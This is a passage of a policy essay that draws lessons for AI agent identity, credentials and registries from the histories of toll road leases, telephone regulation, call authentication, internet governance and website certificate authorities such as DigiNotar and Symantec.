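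The consortium that leased the Indiana Toll Road paid twice what the state's consultants thought the lease was worth. It put in $748 million of its own money and borrowed about $3 billion from banks. Traffic fell short of its forecasts, and a contract meant to protect it against rising interest rates became very expensive when rates fell. Its debt grew from $3.4 billion to $6 billion by 2011, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Indiana Toll Road*, a case study by the Bipartisan Policy Center. The operating company filed for bankruptcy in 2014. An investment fund, IFM, then agreed to pay $5.7 billion for the remaining 66 years of the lease.

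The road stayed open and drivers noticed little change. The lease limited toll increases, so the operator could not simply raise them to cover its mistake. Brookings' *The Indiana Toll Road* points out that the losses fell on lenders and shareholders, while the state kept its $3.8 billion. The case study concludes that the public gained from the consortium's overpayment. That conclusion is uncertain, because IFM offered far more for a shorter lease nine years later, and Indiana had given up 75 years of toll revenue.

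When a road operator goes bankrupt, the road stays in place, and the creditors get paid only if cars keep using it. A bankrupt registry operator could switch off its servers, lose the staff who understand them or sell its records. A government that hired a company to run a registry would therefore need a current copy of the data, control of the signing keys and the right to take over at short notice.

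The lease length also makes little sense for software. Investors want decades to recover the cost of a road because they cannot move it or use it for anything else. A registry has far smaller sunk costs, and its technology may be obsolete in five years. Even roads have worn out sooner than expected. In the 19th century, builders surfaced thousands of miles of road with wooden planks that they expected to last eight years, but the planks wore out in three or four. A turnpike was also often the only way into town, whereas a seller could consult a registry on another continent. The number of agents already in a registry could still keep a seller tied to it.

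### Number plates

Private cars and private toll roads depend on a public identity scheme. New York began requiring owners to register their cars in 1901, but owners made their own plates with their initials on them. Massachusetts issued the first state plates in 1903. The state records who each plate is registered to, and a witness to an accident can report the plate number. A toll operator that photographs passing cars can use the same record to find out whom to bill.

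Anyone can see a vehicle's plate, but the law limits who can learn the keeper's name. American states once disclosed this information readily. In 1989, a man murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. Compulsory registration had created this danger decades before Congress restricted disclosure in 1994, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and insurance.

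A license plate identifies a vehicle, not its driver, and is easy to forge. Plates still work because cars are physical objects. A police officer can stop a car and compare its plate with the manufacturer's serial number, and two cars with the same plate will eventually turn up in different places at once. Nobody can physically stop and inspect an agent, and its developer can legitimately run a thousand copies at once, so finding duplicates doesn't prove forgery. The separation between a visible identifier and a protected name, which Hadfield and colleagues borrow for their registry, carries over to agents, but the physical checks that expose forged plates are not available for them.

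### How the telephone network became a monopoly and how it opened

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the American telephone market, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, refused to connect many of the independents to its network. In cities with two networks, a shop that wanted to take calls from every customer had to subscribe to both.

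AT&T bought many of its rivals. To settle an antitrust dispute in 1913, it promised to restrict further purchases and to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. But in 1921 Congress made telephone mergers easier, and governments came to accept a single network in each area with regulated prices. The Federal Communications Commission began regulating interstate service in 1934. Private companies thus provided telephone service under public rules. A network effect favoured a large company, but AT&T's refusal to connect other companies and the government's tolerance of mergers helped to turn that advantage into a monopoly.

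The first major opening concerned equipment. The Carterfone let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the network, but AT&T's rules banned it anyway. In 1968 the FCC ruled the ban unlawful. AT&T then required customers to attach other companies' equipment through a protective device rented from AT&T. The FCC did not replace this requirement until the second half of the 1970s, when it introduced a registration programme that let any manufacturer sell equipment that met published technical standards.

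The dispute over the protective device is especially relevant to agents because a website that has to admit outside agents could demand security measures that only its own agent can meet easily. Some of its concerns would be genuine, as some of AT&T's may have been. The FCC eventually applied the same technical test to everyone and took the choice of test away from the company that benefited from exclusion. Testing an agent is harder than testing a telephone, because a developer can update an agent overnight, whereas a telephone that passes will behave the same way next year. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces a draft US bill on agents' access to platforms back to Carterfone.

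The government then set out to separate the local networks from the businesses that depended on them. It sued AT&T in 1974, and under the settlement AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984. They became seven regional firms, which had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to just over half by the mid-1990s. Long-distance prices also fell, partly because of competition and partly because regulators had cut the fees that long-distance carriers paid to local companies and moved some of that cost onto customers' monthly bills.

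The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to open the local networks to competition. It required carriers to interconnect, so that a customer of a small new company could call everyone else. Established companies also had to lease parts of their networks to competitors. Companies fought over the leasing rules in court for years, and the FCC abandoned an important part of them after losing a case in 2004. A year later SBC, one of the seven regional firms, bought AT&T and took its name. Interconnection has lasted better than the separation of companies, which mergers partly undid.

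### Keeping a number when changing carriers

The 1996 Act also let landline customers keep their numbers when they changed company. The FCC later extended this right to mobile phones, which Goodman says spurred competition. Before portability, the network used the number itself to determine which company's switch to send a call to. Now the caller's carrier looks up the current route in a shared database. A private contractor runs the database under the FCC's supervision, and no carrier can refuse to release a customer's number.

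Two studies measured how number portability affected prices. Toll-free 800 numbers became portable in 1993, and the economist Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T and MCI then cut their margins on toll-free services. Mobile numbers became portable in November 2003. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011), Minjung Park estimated that prices then fell by about 1 per cent on plans with the fewest minutes, 5 per cent on medium plans and 7 per cent on the largest. Heavy users, who presumably had more contacts to notify of a new number, gained most. These savings are worthwhile, but they do not suggest that portability transforms a market by itself.

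An agent's identifier could be portable in the same way, and more cheaply, because nobody has to rewire anything. The harder part is moving what is attached to it, since a telephone number carries no history that a new carrier needs to trust. An agent's user may want to take along its permissions, its memory of their preferences and its reputation with sellers, and the new provider would have to decide whether to trust the old one's records. Interconnection could also become harder if agents had dedicated channels, as Chan and colleagues propose. Gilbert + Tobin warns that such channels would probably require large-scale re-engineering and new forms of interconnection between competing networks.

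Telephone regulators had time to learn. The Carterfone decision came 16 years before the break-up of AT&T and 28 years before the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and AT&T's wires were still in place at the end of that period. A dominant agent provider could gain or lose its position in a fraction of that time, so a remedy that took 28 years would address a market that no longer existed.

### How carriers sign calls

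Callers can falsify the number that recipients see, a practice called spoofing, so a fraudster can appear to be calling from a bank. Two sets of technical standards, together known as STIR/SHAKEN, let carriers vouch for the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, a set of rules proposed in May 2026, describes the procedure.

Suppose a clinic calls a patient. The clinic's carrier grades the call A, B or C according to how much it knows about the clinic and its right to use the number. It puts the grade, the number and its own name into a token, signs the token and sends it with the call. The patient's carrier checks the signature and can then use the grade, along with other evidence, to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

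TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) that 54.8 per cent of the calls its customers received that month arrived with a signature, the highest share it had recorded.

| Grade | What the carrier vouches for | Share of calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
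| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Three kinds of organisation control which carriers can sign calls. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the policies. A contractor, iconectiv, applies them and gives approved carriers a token that entitles them to a certificate. Eleven certification authorities issue the certificates, which carriers have to renew, as websites renew theirs. Carriers pay for the scheme. STI-GA (2026) set their 2026 fees at $450 to $97,500, depending mainly on revenue.

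A consortium provides this scheme, and the law requires carriers to use it. The FCC had proposed making it compulsory if the major carriers did not adopt it voluntarily by the end of 2019. Congress then ordered a mandate, which the FCC issued in 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). The FCC left governance to the industry at first because it did not know what problems would arise.

### What a signature has not stopped

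Signing has spread unevenly. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that in 2025 the largest carriers signed 85 per cent of the traffic between them, while smaller carriers signed only 17.5 per cent of theirs. Old equipment is one obstacle, since the scheme works only on networks that use internet technology. Still, the share of calls arriving with an A rose from 30.1 per cent in December 2025 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*) to 33.8 per cent in August 2026.

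Robocalls are still common. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) cites an estimate of 4.35 billion for that month, of which 2.13 billion were telemarketing or suspected scams. The rest include calls people may want, such as appointment reminders. The twelve-month total of 48.7 billion was the lowest for any such period since September 2022, and complaints to the FCC also fell between 2020 and 2024, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. Signing may have contributed to these declines, but carriers also began blocking more calls and the FCC removed some providers, so the effect of signing cannot be determined from these figures.

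In TransNexus's data, a call graded C was nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as a call graded A. But far more calls get an A than a C, so about two-fifths of the graded robocalls had an A. A fraudster who legally rents a number can get an A for calls from it without anyone breaking a rule, because the grade reflects the caller's right to use the number, not the purpose of the call. The FCC has accepted this limit. Two trade associations, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), note that it decided in 2022 to judge the scheme by how well it authenticates caller ID.

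Another failure is that many A grades are wrong. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The carrier Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had accepted its customer's word that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

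Carriers have a financial reason to be lenient because they earn money on the calls they carry. One company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls in the traffic it analysed. Yet STI-GA told the FCC that it had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only from carriers that failed to pay their fees or supply the revenue data used to calculate them. In 2025, 99 carriers lost their tokens for non-payment and 99 for missing data, though some later got them back. STI-GA says that some carriers accused of improper grading corrected the problem, and that it moves cautiously to avoid revoking tokens wrongly. However, its board is made up of representatives of the industry it polices.

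The FCC now wants to supervise STI-GA, the industry body, more directly. Its May 2026 proposal would require STI-GA to vet carriers before giving them tokens, investigate suspicious ones without waiting for a formal complaint, and report on its enforcement every quarter. Carriers would also have to refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. Separately, on 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar three Chinese carriers from direct access to US telephone numbers, as Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. Because the FCC has authority over the numbers, it can exclude a carrier this way without relying on STI-GA.

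More public control would also increase the scheme's dependence on the government. The contractor already checks FCC databases before approving a carrier. During the long federal shutdown in 2025, those databases were unavailable or out of date, and new carriers had to wait for the government to reopen. STI-GA cites how quickly industry can react as one reason to keep governance private. That argument is stronger for changing technical standards than for removing bad carriers, which the industry has been slow to do.

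Agents raise much the same problem of trust as telephone calls. An agent's credential shows a seller that some issuer vouched for the agent, so it is only as reliable as that issuer's checks. Even a valid credential can belong to a principal who intends fraud. Issuers that earn a fee for every agent will be tempted, like telephone carriers, to approve customers they should reject, so someone else needs the power to remove issuers.

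Signing is in some ways easier to introduce for agents than for phone calls. Agents' messages already travel over the internet, so no old telephone exchange will strip out the signatures, and developers could adopt signing from the start. Enforcement is harder, because agents act quickly and are easy to copy. The FCC has asked whether ten business days would be enough time for STI-GA to review evidence against a carrier and act. In that time, a fraudster with a valid credential could run thousands of copies of an agent for little more than the cost of the computing.

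## Lessons from the internet

The US Defense Department paid for the internet's first network, a civilian science agency paid for its successor, and companies have carried the traffic since 1995. Engineers write the protocols in open standards bodies, and a nonprofit corporation manages domain names. A separate system of certificates, which companies created and mostly still run, proves websites' identities and is the closest precedent for agents' credentials.

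| Part of the internet | Who pays or paid | Who operates or operated it | Who sets or set the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1969–1990 | US Defense Department | Contractors and the military | Defense Department, with the researchers it funded |
| NSFNET backbone, 1988–1995 | National Science Foundation, Michigan, IBM and MCI | Merit, a university consortium, with IBM and MCI | National Science Foundation |
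| Commercial backbones since 1995 | Customers | Competing companies | The companies, by private agreement |
| Protocols | Participants' employers, members and sponsors | IETF and W3C | Participants or members |
| Top of the domain name system | Fees on domain names | ICANN and Verisign | ICANN, with US approval of changes until 2016 |
| Website certificates | Website owners and donors | Certificate authorities | Browser makers and an industry forum |

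### Public money and a common protocol

In 1968 ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), invited bids to build the switches for ARPANET, a network linking computers at research centres. A private firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), won the contract and installed the first switch in September 1969. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) describes how teams at MIT, RAND and Britain's National Physical Laboratory had all worked on packet switching, the method the network used, without knowing of one another. Several groups had the idea, but ARPA paid for a working network. Larry Roberts, who led the project, later recalled that AT&T had turned down an offer to take over the network in the early 1970s.

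Because ARPA paid for the network, it could also choose the protocols. It hired Stanford, BBN and University College London to develop TCP/IP, which lets separately run networks exchange data, and every computer on ARPANET had to switch to it on 1 January 1983. Nobody has had the authority to order such a switch since the internet became commercial. Engineers published IPv6 in the 1990s to replace the part of TCP/IP that handles addresses, but three decades later only about half of Google's users connect with it.

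The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, did the same with its money. In 1985 it required TCP/IP on its own network, NSFNET, and universities that took its grants had to offer the connection to all qualified users on campus. Two years later it chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster backbone, the long-distance part of the network. According to *NSFNET*, the project's final report, NSF paid $57.9 million over seven and a half years and the State of Michigan paid $5 million. IBM supplied computers and software, and the telephone company MCI supplied lines at reduced prices, because both wanted experience with a technology they hoped to sell. The backbone served 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by April 1995.

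### The handover of the backbone

NSF barred commercial traffic from its backbone but encouraged the regional networks attached to it to sign up businesses. Those businesses needed long-distance connections that NSF would not provide, so companies such as PSI and UUNET built them. The Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997) says that NSF intended this result. Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF programme, co-wrote it, so the account may make the plan seem clearer than it was at the time.

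The first attempt at privatisation was contentious. In 1990 the project's partners created a nonprofit company, ANS, to run the backbone, and a year later ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary to sell access to businesses. PSI, headed by William Schrader, had to compete for the same customers without a federal subsidy. *U.S. Said to Play Favorites in Promoting Nationwide Computer Network* quoted Schrader's complaint that the arrangement was "like taking a federal park and giving it to Kmart". *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (Cook, 1994) reports that NSF's inspector general found the agency had skipped several reviews it should have made of the arrangement. Cook was a persistent critic of the deal, but he also reports that the inspector general still thought, though with less confidence, that Wolff had acted appropriately.

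NSF prepared the final step more openly, publishing a draft plan in 1992 and receiving over 240 pages of comments. Under the plan, NSF gave regional networks money to buy service from commercial providers, and reduced the payments to zero over four years. Providers had to connect to shared exchange points to qualify for this business. Sprint ran the exchange point in New York, and other companies ran those in Washington, Chicago and California. NSF retired its own backbone on 30 April 1995.

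The obligation to connect lasted only as long as the subsidy. Large carriers soon moved much of their traffic to private links on terms they negotiated themselves, and governments had to rely on merger law instead. In 1998 American and European authorities made MCI sell its internet business before it could merge with another carrier, WorldCom. Two years later they opposed WorldCom's proposed purchase of Sprint, and the companies abandoned the deal.

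### Who writes the protocols

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP, has no formal membership and cannot make anyone use its standards. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the groups decide by rough consensus instead of counting votes. The specifications are free. Leiner and colleagues recall that the government originally paid for the meetings, but that by the late 1990s most participants came from equipment makers and covered their own costs. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that earns most of its income from .org domain names, now also supports the IETF.

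Tim Berners-Lee founded W3C at MIT in 1994 to maintain the web's standards. It charges its members fees, and DARPA and the European Commission supported it in its early years. In 2017 it approved a standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers, with about 58 per cent of the votes in favour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had opposed the standard, resigned from W3C.

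Both standards bodies favour organisations that can pay engineers to attend meetings for years. The main protection against a bad standard is that developers can ignore it. They can also ignore the protocols of the Agentic AI Foundation, which companies set up in 2025. Ignoring a standard is much harder once most websites or agents use it.

### Domain names and the end of American stewardship

Names need more central control than protocols do, because two organisations cannot both own the same name. The domain name system is a hierarchy. A small file, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .nl, and those servers list the servers for individual domains.

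In 1993 NSF gave a single company, Network Solutions, the job of registering names under .com and several other endings. NSF paid for registrations until September 1995, when it let the company charge $100 for the first two years of each name. The contract made Network Solutions a private monopoly. Competition began only in 1999, after the US government had turned to a new nonprofit corporation, ICANN, to manage the system. ICANN let many companies sell .com names to the public while one operator kept the central database. That operator is now Verisign, which bought Network Solutions in 2000 for shares worth about $21 billion. A registry of agents could be split in the same way, with competing firms enrolling customers in one shared database so that its fixed cost is not duplicated.

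The US government kept a veto over the root zone until 2016. ICANN processed each proposed change, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) authorised it, and Verisign published the new root zone file. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) describes how this ended. ICANN and Verisign ran a parallel system for 90 days to show that they could produce the file without NTIA. The government let its contract with ICANN expire on 1 October and released Verisign from the need for authorisation on 20 October. New ICANN bylaws took effect at the same time, giving an assembly of internet users, companies and governments the power to remove the board. ICANN (2016) dated the start of the transition to 1998, so it took 18 years.

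The Commerce Department still limits what Verisign can charge for .com names, although NTIA called the privatisation complete. Governments also retain influence through ordinary law. In 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the nonprofit operator of .org to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state where ICANN is based, urged ICANN to refuse its consent, and two weeks later, in April 2020, ICANN did.

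### How a browser checks a website's certificate

Suppose a bank wants to prove that its website is genuine. It creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and sends the public key and its domain name to a certificate authority, usually a company. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a random code at a particular address on the site. It then signs a certificate that ties the domain name to the public key for a fixed period.

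When a customer visits, the site sends the certificate to the browser, which checks the name, the dates and the signature. The authority signs everyday certificates with an intermediate key, which it certifies with a root key kept offline. The browser follows the signatures back to a root on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. The site also signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key. These checks prove only control of a domain, so a fraudster can still get a valid certificate for a lookalike address.

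Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, maintain the main lists of trusted root certificates. They and the certificate authorities agree on minimum rules through an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. The list maintainers can enforce these rules by removing an authority's root certificate from their lists.

Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any domain, so an attacker needs to break into only one. If a browser trusted 100 independent authorities and each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Even a bank that chose the most careful authority would be exposed to a breach at any of the others.

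An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, either by publishing a signed list of revoked certificates or by responding to browsers' requests to check individual ones through the Online Certificate Status Protocol. These requests reveal to the authority which sites people visit. Most browsers accepted a certificate if they got no response, since otherwise one failed server could have made thousands of sites unreachable. An attacker who controlled the victim's connection could therefore block the request and get a revoked certificate accepted. Browser makers now send out compact lists of revoked certificates themselves, and the industry cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 in 2029. An agent's credential for a single purchase could expire in minutes, leaving a thief little time to use it, but a thief who stole the issuer's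 key could keep making new credentials.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a private Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July, and created the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it thought it had contained the problem and had not told the public.

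DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every address under google.com. Someone posted it online on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar detected the breach. An Iranian user had noticed a warning in Google's browser, Chrome, which had Google's genuine keys built in. Few other websites had such protection.

Attackers had used the certificate to intercept traffic between Iranian users and Google. The victims' browsers had sent OCSP requests to DigiNotar, from which Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers did not send requests. The investigators found 531 rogue certificates, but there may have been more. The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the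 same machines. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

After the breach at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of its certificates, as CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* records. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* notes that this effectively put DigiNotar out of business, although its parent company had expected little material impact. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The Dutch state had put its own director in charge of DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, but the state had no power over the companies' lists of trusted root certificates. At the state's request, Microsoft delayed the update in the Netherlands by a week so that public bodies could replace their certificates.

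### Public logs of every certificate

Google's engineers responded to failures of this kind with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that the IETF published as an experimental standard in 2013. An authority submits each certificate to several logs before the website uses it. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and the browser rejects certificates without such promises. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. With this system, Google could have seen a rogue google.com certificate from a Dutch company within about a day.

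A log operator could also cheat, so the design makes changes detectable. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. Changing or deleting any certificate would change that final hash. To prove that one certificate is among a billion, the log supplies only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

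The logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, and they help detect one only if somebody is monitoring them. They also make every certified domain name public. A similar log for agents would expose who uses which agent if it listed principals by name. Using pseudonymous identifiers would avoid that, but principals would then need a private way to recognise entries made in their name.

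### How browser makers removed Symantec

The security company Symantec was a much larger certificate authority than DigiNotar. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, and required the company to log all new certificates from 1 June 2016. A second investigation began in January 2017, after someone posted evidence on a Mozilla mailing list that Symantec had issued more certificates improperly. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about security weaknesses at those organisations for some time.

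Google and Symantec disagreed about how many certificates were affected. Google put the number at 30,000 or more, up from an initial 127. Symantec insisted that only the 127 were suspicious, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). No court or regulator settled the question, and Google decided what Chrome would accept.

Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but Symantec kept some of their trust for 21 months after the investigation began because its certificates were so widely used. They made up more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates in January 2015, and Google cited Firefox data in which they accounted for 42 per cent of certificate checks. Rejecting them all immediately would have filled browsers with warnings and taught people to ignore them. Google first proposed to shorten the certificates' accepted lives in stages. After a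 public debate, it decided to reject certificates issued before June 2016 in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, later than either its own first proposal or Mozilla's. In the meantime, Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30 per cent stake.

Website owners lost time and faced disruption because of the change. One complained on the public mailing list that Google was hurting innocent bystanders, and another participant told them to blame Symantec. Google also had a conflict of interest, because it had announced its own certificate authority that January. The public discussion made any favouritism easier to spot, but Google chose to hold it. Google observed that Microsoft and Apple did not announce such decisions in advance.

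Browser makers could discipline certificate authorities because a few browsers serve almost everyone on the web. Nobody yet has similar power over the issuers of agents' credentials. If thousands of sellers each chose which issuers to trust, a careless issuer could survive for a long time. If they all relied on one card network or web traffic company, that company could remove a bad issuer quickly, but it could also remove a competitor. The industry body that oversees caller authentication, by contrast, has an incentive to be too lenient, because the carriers it polices sit on its board.

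### How encryption spread

A certificate also lets a browser encrypt its traffic with a site, using HTTPS. Chan, who is optimistic about private security partly because of HTTPS, suggests that companies invest in it because well-known failures increase demand and faster processors have made encryption cheaper. The dates only partly support his argument. The browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994, but at the end of 2015 only about 40 per cent of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted. Banks and shops had paid for certificates to protect card numbers, but most other sites had not, because the owner bore the cost and trouble while visitors got most of the protection.

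Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, removed much of that cost. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and researchers at the University of Michigan started it with corporate sponsors, and it opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server requests and renews them automatically. Let's Encrypt was not yet on the root lists, but browsers accepted its certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established commercial authority, vouched for it with a signature. By February 2020 it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a yearly budget of $3.35 million, or less than two cents a site.

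By then Firefox users loaded 81 per cent of pages over HTTPS. Let's Encrypt was not the only reason. Google had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in search results in 2014, and from 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance in 2013 had given companies another reason to encrypt. In 2015 the US government also ordered its own agencies to use HTTPS on all public websites.

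Private actors therefore underinvested in encryption for about twenty years, then largely fixed the problem without a law that applied to them. Donations paid for the free certificates, and browser makers pressured sites that had ignored the risk. Chan and colleagues imagine similar pressure on agents, with warnings against dealing with those that lack certain safeguards. Free certificates would be harder to provide for agents. Software can check who controls a domain at almost no cost, but checking that a principal is a real company, or that an agent behaves as its developer promises, may require staff and access to official records.

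### Did the government build the internet?

In 2012 President Obama said that government research had created the internet. Gordon Crovitz, a columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, called the government's role an urban legend and gave much of the credit to Xerox.

Obama's account of the internet leaves out the role of companies. BBN built ARPANET's switches, IBM and MCI contributed to NSFNET, and private investors paid for most of the network's later growth. His account also leaves out the government's mistakes. In 1988 the United States chose to require OSI, a rival to the TCP/IP protocols, for its own purchases. It dropped the requirement in 1995, after TCP/IP had become the dominant standard.

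Crovitz's version leaves out more. Xerox invented Ethernet, which connects computers within a building, but DARPA funded TCP/IP, which connects separate networks. AT&T had the wires and the money to build a national data network but declined ARPANET. Even the commercial web had public origins, since Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, which European governments funded, and several of Netscape's founders had written an earlier browser at an NSF-funded centre.

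Government funding for the internet was most valuable when companies saw no market for it. Companies already see a market for agents and are paying for identity, payment and communication systems themselves, so the internet's history offers little support for publicly funding those systems. Monitoring that mainly protects third parties is closer to ARPANET's situation, because companies have less reason to fund it.

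The internet's history is a stronger argument for setting conditions early. NSF could insist on a common protocol and shared exchange points because universities needed its grants. It set no comparable condition on domain registration, where a monopoly lasted six years. A government that doesn't fund agent infrastructure has less to bargain with, but it still controls the official records that prove a principal's identity. It could open those records only to registries that let users move their own registry records elsewhere. Agencies that buy agents could also make open protocols a condition of purchase.

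Withdrawing public control from established internet infrastructure was easier than introducing it. The US government gave up its veto over the DNS root zone after 18 years, and internet users noticed nothing. The European Union tried to gain influence over browsers' lists of trusted certificate issuers about three decades after companies had created them. A 2024 law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from issuers that European governments supervise. Mozilla and hundreds of researchers had warned that browsers would be unable to drop a dangerous issuer, and the final text lets browsers take precautions when they have substantiated security concerns.

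## Who identifies an agent

A website's certificate proves only that someone controls a domain name. A bank or tax office that deals with an agent may need to know which agent it is, whose agent it is, what it is allowed to do, and whether it is trustworthy. All of this is often called "identity", but each answer needs different evidence, held by different organisations.

| Question | Evidence | Who holds the evidence |
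|---|---|---|
| Which agent is it? | A key that only this agent can use | The company that runs the agent |
| Whose agent is it? | A record tying the agent to a person or company | States, and firms that have checked official documents |
| What may it do? | A delegation that the principal has signed | The principal |
| Is it trustworthy? | Test results and past conduct | Developers, testers and earlier customers |

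A tax office may know that a shopkeeper owns an agent and has authorised it to file her return, without knowing whether it adds up figures correctly. Who or what needs to be identified also depends on the purpose. A victim seeking compensation has to find the principal, while an engineer trying to stop a faulty agent has to find the agent itself.

### Copies, forks and mergers

An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory, tools and keys, and its developer can copy or replace any of them. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want identity protocols to track agents' genealogy and authorisations over time, and to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

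Suppose a shop makes a thousand copies of its purchasing agent for the Christmas season. If all the copies share one key, a supplier sees a thousand simultaneous orders from one identifier. If a prompt injection misleads one copy, the shop can't cancel the key without stopping the other 999. Separate keys would allow the shop to stop just one, but somebody would have to issue, record and cancel a thousand of them. This work increases when agents are very short-lived. A principal who ran 20-millisecond agents one after another would use 4.32 million identifiers a day, and if a registry charged $1 for each, the daily bill would be $4.32 million.

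A fork is a copy of an agent that develops separately. Two copies may have different instructions within hours, yet both can cite the record of honest transactions built up before the fork. A fraudster who bought one well-regarded agent could fork it repeatedly and use its reputation to deceive people with each copy.

Merging agents causes trouble with permissions. One agent may be allowed to spend $450 on travel, and another to read its principal's medical records. If a developer merges them and the merged agent keeps both permissions, it can use medical information while shopping, which the principal never agreed to. Requiring a new identifier and a new delegation would be safer, although the merged agent would then lose its history. An agent can also change overnight if its developer replaces the model. Its key stays the same, but earlier test results no longer describe it.

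Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by attaching the identifier to something more stable than the agent, such as the principal.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia gives every resident an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, writes that state registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under this code. Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares it to an address. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger can't log in or sign with it alone, because both also require an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, with a PIN. Estonians log in this way nearly 500 million times a year, about once a day per resident.

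Estonia also keeps digital records of who may act for whom. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself, and the tax office's system checks that the company has given her access. Each record contains the codes of whoever grants and whoever receives the authority, its scope and its end date. Scopes can be very narrow, and Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. But an AI agent that does the accountant's work has no code of its own to record. It logs in as the owner, and the tax office cannot tell the two apart.

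In August 2026, Ilves described, as a personal view of the public discussion, a design that would fill this gap with a "linked machine identity". A person would request a second code in the same format as their personal code, probably beginning with 9. Ordinary personal codes begin with a digit from 1 to 8, depending on the holder's sex and century of birth, so officials could recognise the new ones at a glance. The state would keep the new codes in a separate register that linked each one to its owner. The owner would then give the second code permissions, much as a company gives permissions to its accountant, and the agent would log in with that code.

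The second code would belong to the person, not to any one agent. Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer, argues that someone may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in one day and needs a single identity to entrust to all of them. This avoids the problem of copies, because the register does not have to change when an agent forks. However, the code alone would not show which agent had filed a faulty tax return, and cancelling it would stop them all.

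#### From digital identities to a label

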